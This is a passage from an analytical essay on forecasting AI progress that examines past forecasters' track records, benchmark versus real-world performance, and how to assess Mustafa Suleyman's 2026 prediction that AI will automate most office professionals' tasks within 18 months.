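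The success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks varies widely with the kind of work, so a change in the overall rate could reflect different tasks rather than better agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports 79% for monitoring training runs, 72% for answering technical questions, 29% for building environments for training and testing models, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

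When success rates differ this much between kinds of work, the average can rise without any progress. Suppose researchers give agents only two kinds of work, monitoring and code for running models. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to three fifths, the average success rate rises from 36% to 57%, even though the agents are no better at either. OpenAI itself warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This is a serious possibility, because in OpenAI's September figures, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates, technical help and monitoring, were among the uses that grew most between January and August. But researchers were also delegating more high-level work, which would hide real progress.

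AI can be very useful at these success rates. Infobae reported that in an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. Yet researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. A person who gives an agent ten tasks, discards the failures and fixes the rest may get far more done, but has to know which results to discard. Patients and clients consult professionals because they usually can't make that judgment themselves.

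### How far a leap on a test should move a forecast

A leap on a test is good evidence that AI will do better at similar tasks, but weaker evidence about work that is less like the test. As a rough measure of the difference, GPT-5.5's log-odds of success were 4.4 lower on whole freelance projects than on GDPval's tasks. Log-odds on the Remote Labor Index have recently risen by 2.7 a year, and at that pace AI would need about 20 months to close the gap. A forecaster who sees AI match professionals on set tasks might therefore expect it to match them on complete projects a year or two later, and later still in professions where AI improves more slowly than in freelance work.

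Exam results deserve much less weight. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will do expert-level work in some profession without supervision within two years, and then AI's score on that profession's exam leaps. The probability of such a leap might be 90% if AI will reach that level in time and 60% if it won't. The 60% is fairly high because AI's scores leapt in both law and medicine between 2022 and 2024, but neither profession had unsupervised expert-level AI two years later. The leap multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the forecaster's estimate from 20% to 27%.

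A similar leap on complete cases, with clients' real files and experienced practitioners as judges, should count for far more. If the leap had a 60% chance when the forecast is right and only a 10% chance when it is wrong, seeing it would multiply the odds that the forecast is right by six, raising the probability from 20% to 60%. These inputs are all guesses, but even quite large changes to them would not close the gap between 27% and 60%.

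A randomised trial on real cases could replace guesses about whether test results predict professional performance. A legal clinic or medical practice could randomly assign new cases to an experienced professional, a professional with AI, or AI alone. Another professional would check the AI's work for dangerous errors and record what the AI would have sent without the check. Senior practitioners would grade the results without knowing which group had produced them, and the researchers would follow the cases for long enough to see which advice failed. Repeating the trial with several generations of models could show whether success in practice rose with benchmark scores.

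The trial would have to be large, because the errors that matter most are rare. If AI made serious errors in 2% of cases and professionals in 1%, the trial would need about 2,300 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. None of the comparisons with lawyers or doctors working alone came near that size. If serious errors fell steadily as benchmark scores rose, forecasters could extrapolate from the benchmarks with much more confidence. But if a model that scored 95% made about as many serious errors as one that scored 70%, even a large jump in test scores would be little reason to expect AI to practise on its own.

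## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Past forecasts also help us judge how far to trust a new one. In recent years several groups of forecasters have made predictions with exact numbers and dates, and enough of those dates have passed to show which groups tend to underestimate the pace of progress and which overestimate it.

### Who expected too little and who expected too much

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened, and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI experts did so to a lesser degree. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic.

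| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above most others) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
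| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd made his formal forecasts as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the panel's results, notes that most of the forecasts predicted far less progress than AI company leaders were warning about. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the chance is the same every year, that implies only about a 5% chance of it happening within ten months, as it did.

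According to Todd, someone who assumed that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Leaders should be good at forecasts this short, because they see models long before the public does and their promises are partly plans for what their staff will work on.

The rule is less useful for longer-term promises. Todd looked at only 18 months of forecasts, which is too short a period to show the full delay of a promise with a five-year timeline. The period was also unusual. Other forecasters probably also assumed, like Todd, a pace between the one before 2024 and the faster one since, so the many forecasts that were too slow may reflect one shared mistake. If progress slowed down, the same people's forecasts could all be too fast.

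### Forecasts of test scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to reach 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3%, about what they had expected for 2025.

Google's Minerva accounts for the whole error. It raised the record from 7% to 50%, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), and Google published the result on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic, so one year of results is very weak evidence about whether people are biased.

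Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023 scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. He was close on both, with the true score at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He ranked himself level with Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and placed AI experts next and two sets of superforecasters last. He was judging his own work on two questions, and for some groups he used a later Metaculus forecast in place of results that did not exist yet. A larger tournament has since supported his ranking of experts above superforecasters on AI.

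In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risk with 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Participants had given low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve.

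| What AI achieved | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times as much probability as the other group did. Multiplying the four ratios together gives odds of about 65 to 1 that the experts were the better guide to AI. This overstates their advantage, because all four results came from language models improving faster than either group expected. Counted as one piece of evidence, the results favour the experts by roughly three to one.

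Superforecasters and experts both expected far more progress than occurred in making hydrogen from renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The tournament also gives some support to extrapolation. Two simple rules, one extending the current trend and the other assuming no change, beat individual forecasters. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not beat the trend rule. However, many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, on which such rules do well, whereas assuming no change would have been useless for predicting AI's scores on MATH.

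Forecasters did better in 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the survey of 421 people that produced the accurate median for FrontierMath and found that most of the other medians were also close to the actual results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.0 too low |
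| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.6 too low |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 too high |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Not a percentage |

The one large error was on Cybench, where the forecast was off by 20 percentage points. Based on respondents' explanations, Epoch AI thinks some relied on a sense that the test was hard instead of extending the trend in scores. Others considered how AI companies would behave as well as what AI could do, and expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny.

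The forecasters overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified by seven points. Their error on OSWorld was almost 13 points, but the two errors were about the same size in log-odds. Some had argued that scores approach a benchmark's limit quickly once they start to climb, which is usually true, and expected this to happen on SWE-bench Verified within the year.

These results seem to conflict with Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress, but the respondents were unusually optimistic. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. If their benchmark forecasts were roughly right, it is not surprising that more cautious groups underestimated progress.

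Accuracy over one year did not show who was right about the longer term. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the 2025 scores about as well as those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about how much those scores matter. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores is therefore little reason to accept someone's date for expert-level AI.

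### Surveys over longer periods

AI researchers' forecasts over several years have sometimes been very accurate and sometimes very wrong. Katja Grace, who led the survey of 2,778 researchers, ran an earlier one in 2016 with 352 respondents. They gave dates for 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Alexander checked the dates in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The forecast for the essay was exactly right. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, so the forecasts showed no sign of bias toward early or late dates.

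Grace repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Respondents had expected five of the nine to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT achieved them about three months after the survey. Respondents also predicted that some milestones were years away when AI had already reached them. For example, they expected AI to win at poker in 2027, although a program had beaten champions in 2019.

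Alexander's explanation is that people choose a delay that sounds reasonable and add it to the current year. If a problem sounds moderately hard, they say six years, whether they are asked in 2016 or in 2022. Between the two surveys, the median forecast date moved three years later, half the time that had passed. His explanation fits Armstrong and Sotala's finding that older predictions often put human-level AI about two decades ahead. It also implies that the 2016 researchers may have been lucky, because the delay that sounded right to them happened to match AI's later progress.

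Forecasts made further ahead are not always less accurate. Open Philanthropy (2023), a funder of AI research, analysed 69 resolved questions that it had commissioned from Metaculus. It found no clear difference in accuracy between questions that closed to forecasts less than a year before the answer was known and those that closed about two years before. Metaculus did only slightly better than chance on both, so the longer-range forecasts were no worse largely because the shorter-range ones were not very good.

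### Predictions by people who build AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Simon had helped write some of the first programs that proved theorems in logic, and he expected the same approach to extend to everything else. His deadline passed in 1985, and even tripling his 20 years, the top of the range in Todd's rule, would have extended it only to 2025.

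Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, made a bolder forecast in the 1970s that machines would reach the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years (quoted in Carlini, 2025, *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*). Both men knew more about AI than almost anyone else at the time, but they wrongly assumed that the methods that worked on puzzles with exact rules would also work for jobs.

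**AI-written code.** Dario Amodei's prediction is much harder to grade. In March 2025 he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean everyone's code. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development is nowhere* says the prediction had failed by September on that reading, but adds that AI's share of code across many industries would be extremely difficult to measure.

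A more generous reading limits the prediction to Anthropic. Seven months after making it, Amodei reportedly said that AI wrote 90% of the code there, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was not true. It may have been true by January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who created the company's programming tool Claude Code, put the share across Anthropic at "pretty much 100%". In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), the blogger John Gruber recalls that he saved the prediction expecting to laugh at it, but a year later thought that AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines of code.

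Amodei was therefore probably too early even about his own company, but only by months. Ten months is well within the range that Todd's rule would give for a six-month promise. Nobody has a reliable count for the rest of the world, so nobody can say whether or when the prediction came true there. The wording is also a problem, because a programmer who decides what a program should do, has AI write it and then checks the result has written none of the code but done much of the work. A prediction about the share of programming jobs AI could do unaided would have taken longer to come true.

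**The research intern.** OpenAI did better with a target it set in the autumn of 2025, to have an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September it announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI had also written the definition of the goal, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, makes clear that the metrics were the company's own.

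This matters because the definition is loose. It includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but OpenAI doesn't specify a success rate, so a system could qualify whether it completed such tasks one time in five or nearly every time. OpenAI also reported that its agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. Kahn describes this as three days of research output, but OpenAI was counting how long the agents ran, including time spent on failed experiments.

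OpenAI's figures, which there is no reason to doubt, show that its researchers relied on agents far more in August than in January. But the announcement is weak evidence that AI companies forecast well, because a company that defines the milestone itself can hardly miss the date by much. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An outside evaluator could make that a real test by choosing the tasks and the required success rate now.

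### Calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if their probabilities match how often things happen. Events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Their 90% intervals, which are ranges they are 90% sure contain the answer, contain it about 90% of the time.

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) invited readers of his website to make 30 forecasts for 2027 and 2030. One asked what percentage of human entrants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025) reports in *AI forecasting retrospective* that the readers' 90% intervals for this question overlapped so little that at least half would miss the answer, whatever it turned out to be. Anyone who felt unsure could have answered "0 to 100".

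Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, which matters because even well-calibrated people may all be wrong together on a single question. If no answer falls inside more than half of the readers' 90% intervals, the average reader's intervals contain the truth at most 50% of the time. Assuming that errors follow a bell curve, intervals that should reach 1.64 standard deviations either side of the middle reach only 0.67, so they would have needed to be about 2.4 times as wide.

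Carlini found this both among people who expected AI to change everything and among those who expected it to come to nothing. He had been in the second group, and dismissed language models as toys until about 2021. His own forecast ranges are now very wide. In March 2025 he thought models could do most mental work better than human experts in three to five years, but also that they could merely become cheaper and somewhat better.

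Outcomes since the 2022 survey of AI researchers support Carlini. Alexander reports that eight of the nine milestones AI had reached came so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance. Those eight should be compared with all 32 milestones, because counting only the nine that AI had reached gives a misleading failure rate of almost 90%. Well-calibrated researchers should have expected about three of the 32 to arrive that early, but eight already had within a year or so.

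Wide ranges alone do not make someone a good forecaster, because answering "0 to 100" to every question is useless even though it is never wrong. Steinhardt attributes his own wider ranges mainly to practice, and suggests that most beginners don't realise how wide a 95% interval needs to be.

### Did forecasts of economic change run too fast?

Many people believe that forecasters underestimate how quickly AI's test scores will rise and overestimate how quickly AI will affect the economy. Dwarkesh Patel has similarly said that models become impressive at the rate optimists predict, but useful only at the slower rate sceptics predict.

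In Open Philanthropy's analysis, Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The analysis is thin evidence that forecasters overestimate AI's economic effects. They overestimated economic indicators by so little that chance could explain it, and those indicators included the share prices of technology companies, which depend on interest rates and much else besides AI. Almost all of the answers also came in before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

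Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low. The median respondent in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying the 3.4-fold growth that respondents expected to the correct figure gives $22 billion, so the old figure explains roughly half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from expecting too little growth. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

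Revenue can grow this fast without much effect on the wider economy. The United States produces more than $30 trillion of goods and services a year, so $100 billion of sales, some of them abroad, equals about a third of one per cent of that. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on growth or employment by now. The only clear overestimate in the 2025 survey was of public concern about technology. The median respondent thought that 2% of Americans would name it as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

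The economic forecasts that predicted change far too early came from individuals. In 2025 one commentator predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Hinton's advice about radiologists and Simon's prediction about all human work are other examples. Most of the forecasts that predicted progress too late are survey medians. Much of the apparent difference between forecasts about benchmarks and forecasts about the economy may therefore come from comparing survey groups with individuals who make striking claims in public.

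### Which predictions people remember

Striking claims are easier to remember, and this alone can make forecasters look too optimistic. Suppose 100 people forecast an event that is 20 months away. Their forecasts are right on average, and about two thirds fall between 10 and 40 months. The five shortest forecasts will then typically be about five months. If journalists quote only those five, the public will conclude that AI forecasters expect events in a quarter of the time they actually take.

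*2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 public predictions about 2025, including Amodei's. Ten were false or mostly false, and nine of those overestimated AI progress. The collection warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. Some of the nine missed by less than a year. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and nine months after the deadline OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems.

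Several predictions for 2026 in the same collection can now be checked. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said that AI would probably be able to do any job on the other side of a screen better, faster and more cheaply. He was wrong. The best model on the Remote Labor Index completed 16% of freelance projects in July. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of the year, but he didn't specify a success rate. On METR's tasks, the best model had passed eight hours by then at a 50% success rate but had reached only three or four hours at 80%, so his forecast held only at the lower rate.

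In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". This one success does not establish that Schmidt has a good method, because so many people were making predictions that somebody was likely to be right about mathematics.

Counting every prediction a forecaster makes avoids selection bias. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has published about ten predictions a year since 2018 and graded them all a year later. Of 69 predictions, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. The writers grade their own predictions and choose events they think are unlikely, so the 48% success rate is hard to compare with anyone else's. Many of the failed predictions were right about what would happen but too early, such as a 2023 prediction that someone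 would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. In the predictions up to 2024, the writers did best on products and companies' behaviour, with 75% right when a partial success counts as half, and worst on investment and geopolitics, with 38%. The two weakest categories had only four predictions each, so one more success would have changed the ranking.

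## How to treat a confident prediction of expert-level AI within two years

In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the *Financial Times* a prediction about office professionals that specifies both the work and the date. Its deadline is still months away, so it is a good case for learning how to assess a short-term prediction before anyone knows the outcome.

### What Suleyman said, and what he said later

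The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes Suleyman as expecting "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He then said of work done at a computer, such as that of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, which puts the deadline between February and August 2027. Only the second statement has a date, and it omits "if not all".

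Some of the press took this as a prediction about jobs. For example, Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* says Suleyman claimed in February that AI would replace office workers. In a podcast interview released on 8 June, Suleyman pointed out that he had said "tasks", according to CXM's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction*. His new examples were sending an email, talking to a colleague and putting together a PowerPoint. He said AI would do more and more of this, but that this "does not necessarily mean that the role goes away at all", according to The Verge's *Microsoft AI chief walks back comments about AI taking over white-collar work*.

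Suleyman was right about his original wording. But the June version is also weaker in ways unrelated to jobs, because it covers small parts of the working day instead of most of a lawyer's tasks and has no deadline. Anyone who scores the prediction should use the February wording, since forecasters can hardly be wrong if they can restate their claims four months later.

Professionals could also lose their jobs if AI took over only some of their tasks. If it took over half of every lawyer's work, demand for legal services would have to double to keep them all employed.

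Other company leaders softened their forecasts about jobs around the same time. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by May and admitted that his "intuitions were just off" (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*). His missed forecast is evidence about how employers use AI, but only weak evidence about which tasks AI can do.

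On 6 October Suleyman posted on X a much lower estimate by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, that AI will replace only about 5% of human work over the next decade. Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade* explains that Suleyman was summarising Acemoglu's argument to introduce the first issue of a magazine that Microsoft AI publishes. Some headlines, such as the one on IT之家's *10年内仅5%* (2026), presented the estimate as a Nobel laureate's assurance that AI would not take people's jobs on a large scale. Suleyman evidently has some sympathy with the argument, but in the reported post he neither makes a new forecast of his own nor withdraws his old one.

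Acemoglu's estimate is also closer to Suleyman's than it first appears. According to Inc. Russia, Acemoglu reckons that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to do simple office and mental tasks that make up about 20% of work in the American economy. Judging by how electricity and computers spread, he expects businesses to automate only a quarter of that within ten years, or 5% of all work. If desk work made up 40% of all work (an invented figure), the 20% that AI could do would be half of all desk work. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly businesses will use AI. Acemoglu calls his estimate rough and accepts that AI models have improved faster than he expected.

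### Restating the claim so that someone can score it

Suleyman's prediction doesn't specify how to count tasks, how good the work has to be, who judges it, or whether a person may check it. Depending on those details, it either came true almost at once or will almost certainly fail.

| Reading | What has to be true by August 2027 | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Set tasks | Experts find AI's work at least as good as a professional's in most blind comparisons | GPT-5.5 managed this in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval in April 2026 |
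| Unsupervised tasks | AI does most of a professional's tasks dependably, from the client's own files | OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026 |
| Use | Firms leave most of these tasks to AI without a person checking | A licensed professional still has to answer for most medical and legal work |
| Jobs | Firms need far fewer professionals | Suleyman says he did not mean this |

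The first reading is too easy to satisfy, because someone has to select the files and write the instructions before AI can start on a GDPval task. The third is the most literal, since nobody would call a task automated while people still did it, but under that reading the prediction would almost certainly fail. At Acemoglu's pace of a quarter in ten years, businesses would take 18 months to automate only about 4% of the work AI could do. In the July lecture published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argues that nothing AI companies achieve in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

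The second reading is the fairest test of expert-level AI. A scorable version might be that by 31 August 2027, an AI system on general sale will be able to do, without help, more than half of the tasks in each of the four occupations Suleyman named. Experienced practitioners who do not know who did the work would have to accept at least 80% of it. That threshold is generous to AI, because clients expect more of a lawyer, but any fixed number is better than none. The rest of this section uses this version, which does not consider whether anyone adopts the system.

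### The evidence and the incentives behind it

In February, Suleyman based his prediction mainly on the exponential growth of computing power, according to *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026). He gave more detail in a June interview with The Verge, *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*. He said that over 15 years developers had applied a trillion times more computing power to essentially the same kind of model, and that each tenfold increase had produced a similar gain on benchmarks for text, images, audio and code. He thinks AI already matches people at programming, and he expects the next few tenfold increases to bring it level with them on many more tasks.

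This is a reasonable argument for continued progress, but it does not support his date. A trillionfold increase over 15 years is 12 tenfold increases, or an average of 0.8 a year. At that pace, 18 months would bring 1.2 tenfold increases, and three, if that is what "few" means, would take almost four years. To justify a deadline, he would also have to say how far AI was from human level in February and how much of that distance each tenfold increase covers.

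Suleyman's interviewer, who has a background in law, raised the main objection, which is that a computer can run a program to see whether it works, but nobody can check a legal argument that way. Suleyman replied that good code also takes judgment, and that chatbots now converse at a human level even though conversation has no automatic test either. Asked how he measured that, he said his AI assistant's daily briefing was better than his chief of staff could produce, and that millions of people turn to chatbots for advice and emotional support.

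His reply shows that AI can improve at work that a computer cannot mark, but it is much less convincing about expert work. A person can tell whether a summary of their own email is useful, but a client who likes their lawyer's advice may not find out for years whether it was right. The evidence from the professions was also modest when he made his prediction. Angelo cites a 2025 Thomson Reuters report which found that lawyers, accountants and auditors were trying AI for tasks such as document review, but that it had made them only marginally more productive.

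Suleyman also has a commercial interest in the prediction. Microsoft sells AI tools to businesses and is building its own models to depend less on OpenAI. In the June interview, he called superintelligence "basically the most valuable technology of all time". Acemoglu warns in Mint's *The world needs a pro-human AI agenda* that AI developers gain customers and investors by creating the impression that revolutionary breakthroughs are imminent.

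Suleyman's confidence adds little to the reasons he gives, because he would probably have sounded optimistic whether or not the evidence justified it. Those reasons are mostly the trend itself, so a forecaster who has already extrapolated the trend should not count his prediction as separate support. Still, his incentive to make the prediction does not make it false, and he knows things that outsiders do not. Todd's rule that company leaders' promises take one to three times as long as they say would put the date between February 2027 and August 2030.

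### What the trend implies for August 2027

In February 2026, the best model had a METR time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success. If its horizon at 80% success was 5.5 times shorter, as GPT-5's was, the model could complete software tasks of about 2.2 hours with 80% success. Other professions probably lag behind software, but nobody knows by how much. The table gives rough estimates of the 80% horizon in August 2027 for three doubling times and three possible gaps between software and other professions.

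| Horizon in the profession, compared with software | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times shorter | 14 hours | 4.9 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 30 times shorter | 4.7 hours | 1.6 hours | 26 minutes |
| 100 times shorter | 1.4 hours | 30 minutes | 8 minutes |

If half of a professional's tasks take an hour or less, AI needs an 80% horizon of about one hour, which it reaches in six of the nine cases. A forecaster who thought all nine equally likely would give the prediction a 67% chance. If the typical task takes two hours, only three of the nine cases are fast enough, and the chance falls to 33%. Doubling the typical task length therefore halves the estimate, and Suleyman did not mention task length.

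The middle row is probably the most realistic for work outside a test. With a four-month doubling time, the 80% horizon in software would have been almost nine hours by October 2026, about 30 times the 16 minutes implied by OpenAI's records of real research tasks. The columns may also be too optimistic, because the 80% horizon in those records was growing at a rate that would double it only every 19 months or so. At that pace, it would reach just 23 minutes by August 2027. A trend estimate of 60% is therefore somewhat generous, but it is a defensible starting point for someone who trusts METR's trend and thinks most professional tasks are short.

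### Adding the chance that AI needs a breakthrough

The trend estimate assumes that whatever has driven progress so far will be enough to reach expert level. If AI first needs one breakthrough, such as a way to learn on the job, the random-arrival model gives a 26% chance of getting it within 18 months. If it needs two, one after the other, the chance of getting both in that time is 4%.

A forecaster who cannot decide between the two views can give each a weight. If *w* is the probability that existing methods are enough,

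chance of success = *w* × 60% + (1 − *w*) × 26%

With equal weights, the total is 30% + 13% = 43%. If the alternative is that AI needs two breakthroughs, the second term falls to 2% and the total to 32%.

| Probability that existing methods are enough | Otherwise AI needs one breakthrough | Otherwise AI needs two |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 15% |
| 50% | 43% | 32% |
| 80% | 53% | 49% |

The six estimates range from 15% to 53%, and only one is above 50%. Someone with these inputs should not be confident that Suleyman is right, but should not dismiss him either, since even a 15% chance is too large to ignore.

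The weights matter most when the two views give very different probabilities. Raising *w* from 20% to 80% adds 20 points in the middle column and 34 in the last. No experiment measures *w* directly, so two careful people can still make very different forecasts, but they will know that they disagree about whether existing methods are enough to reach expert level.

The estimate also depends on the other inputs. If a breakthrough takes a year to become a product, the 26% falls to 10%, and the estimate with equal weights falls from 43% to 35%. If instead typical tasks take two hours, the trend gives 33%, and the estimate falls from 43% to 30%. Someone who reports 43% without these alternatives claims more precision than the method has.

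The estimate also has to change as the deadline approaches. If the gap were tenfold and the doubling time three or four months, AI would have reached one-hour tasks by early November 2026. OpenAI's records suggest it had not done so by December, which would rule out those two cases. Four of the remaining seven cases still meet the deadline, so the probability based on the trend falls from 67% to 57%. The chance of one breakthrough in the remaining eight months is only 12%, so weighting the two probabilities equally now gives about 35%.

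### What would change the estimate

The Remote Labor Index is probably the best public test to watch before August, because it requires finished projects. Its trend, based on only two scores, points to AI completing half of the projects by about March 2027. A score near 50% around then would support extrapolating to whole pieces of work, while a score still below 30% would count against it.

For the four occupations, the best evidence would be tests on complete cases, or an AI company's offer to accept liability for unsupervised legal or accounting work. A working method for learning on the job would be one of the breakthroughs that critics think AI needs, so someone who had assumed two were needed could move to the middle column of the table.

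Another high exam score or a similar prediction from another chief executive should hardly change the estimate. Layoffs are also weak evidence, since a company may cut jobs because it expects AI to improve or because it hired too many people.

### Wide ranges and early preparation

In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought, Toby Ord recommends a wide range of dates, because anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the equally well-informed people who disagree are wrong. His 80% range for transformative AI runs from three years to 100. Transformative AI is a more demanding milestone than the one Suleyman predicted, so Ord's dates should be later.

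Ord's best example is Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, which had a median of 2030. Split by US presidential term, it gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts during the present term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

Ord warns against two convenient reactions to this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date suits existing plans, which he compares to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. The other is to wait until the experts agree, which probably will not happen until it is too late to do much.

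Ord recommends a spread of plans. Some should pay off if AI arrives soon, because people are least prepared for that outcome, even if it is not the most likely one. Others should take years to mature. His example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The same reasoning applies to training a doctor or founding a research institute. Plans for a later arrival should also depend less on present conditions, since by 2035 different companies may lead the field and voters may feel differently about AI.

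A common reply is that most people should still prepare for expert-level AI to arrive early, because being unprepared does more harm than preparing too soon. Ord largely agrees. He thinks governments and universities prepare too little for early arrival, and that only the small community already working on AI risk may be preparing for it too much.

Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed forecasting methods for the American research organisation RAND, give arguments for and against this reply. If AI arrives late, a government that prepared early still has trained staff and ways of testing AI, which are useful in any case. But money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, and hasty rules may protect large companies from smaller competitors. They also point out that the argument can justify almost any precaution, because a large enough disaster outweighs any drawbacks.

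Comparing costs avoids that problem. Suppose a law firm could spend £50,000 on testing AI properly, which would save it £1 million if AI soon became able to do most of its work. The testing is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 5%. Now suppose the firm is considering hiring no more trainees. This would save £1 million if AI could soon do their work, but would cost £4 million if it could not, because the firm would later be short of experienced lawyers. If *p* is the probability that AI could soon do the trainees' work, the firm breaks even when *p* × 1 = (1 − *p*) × 4, so *p* is 80%.

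These sums are invented, but the estimates in the table of weights, from 15% to 53%, all lie between the two thresholds. So a partner who thinks AI needs two breakthroughs and a partner who trusts the trend should both vote to test AI and to keep hiring trainees. They need a better forecast only for decisions whose threshold falls between their estimates.

### Decisions that do not need a date

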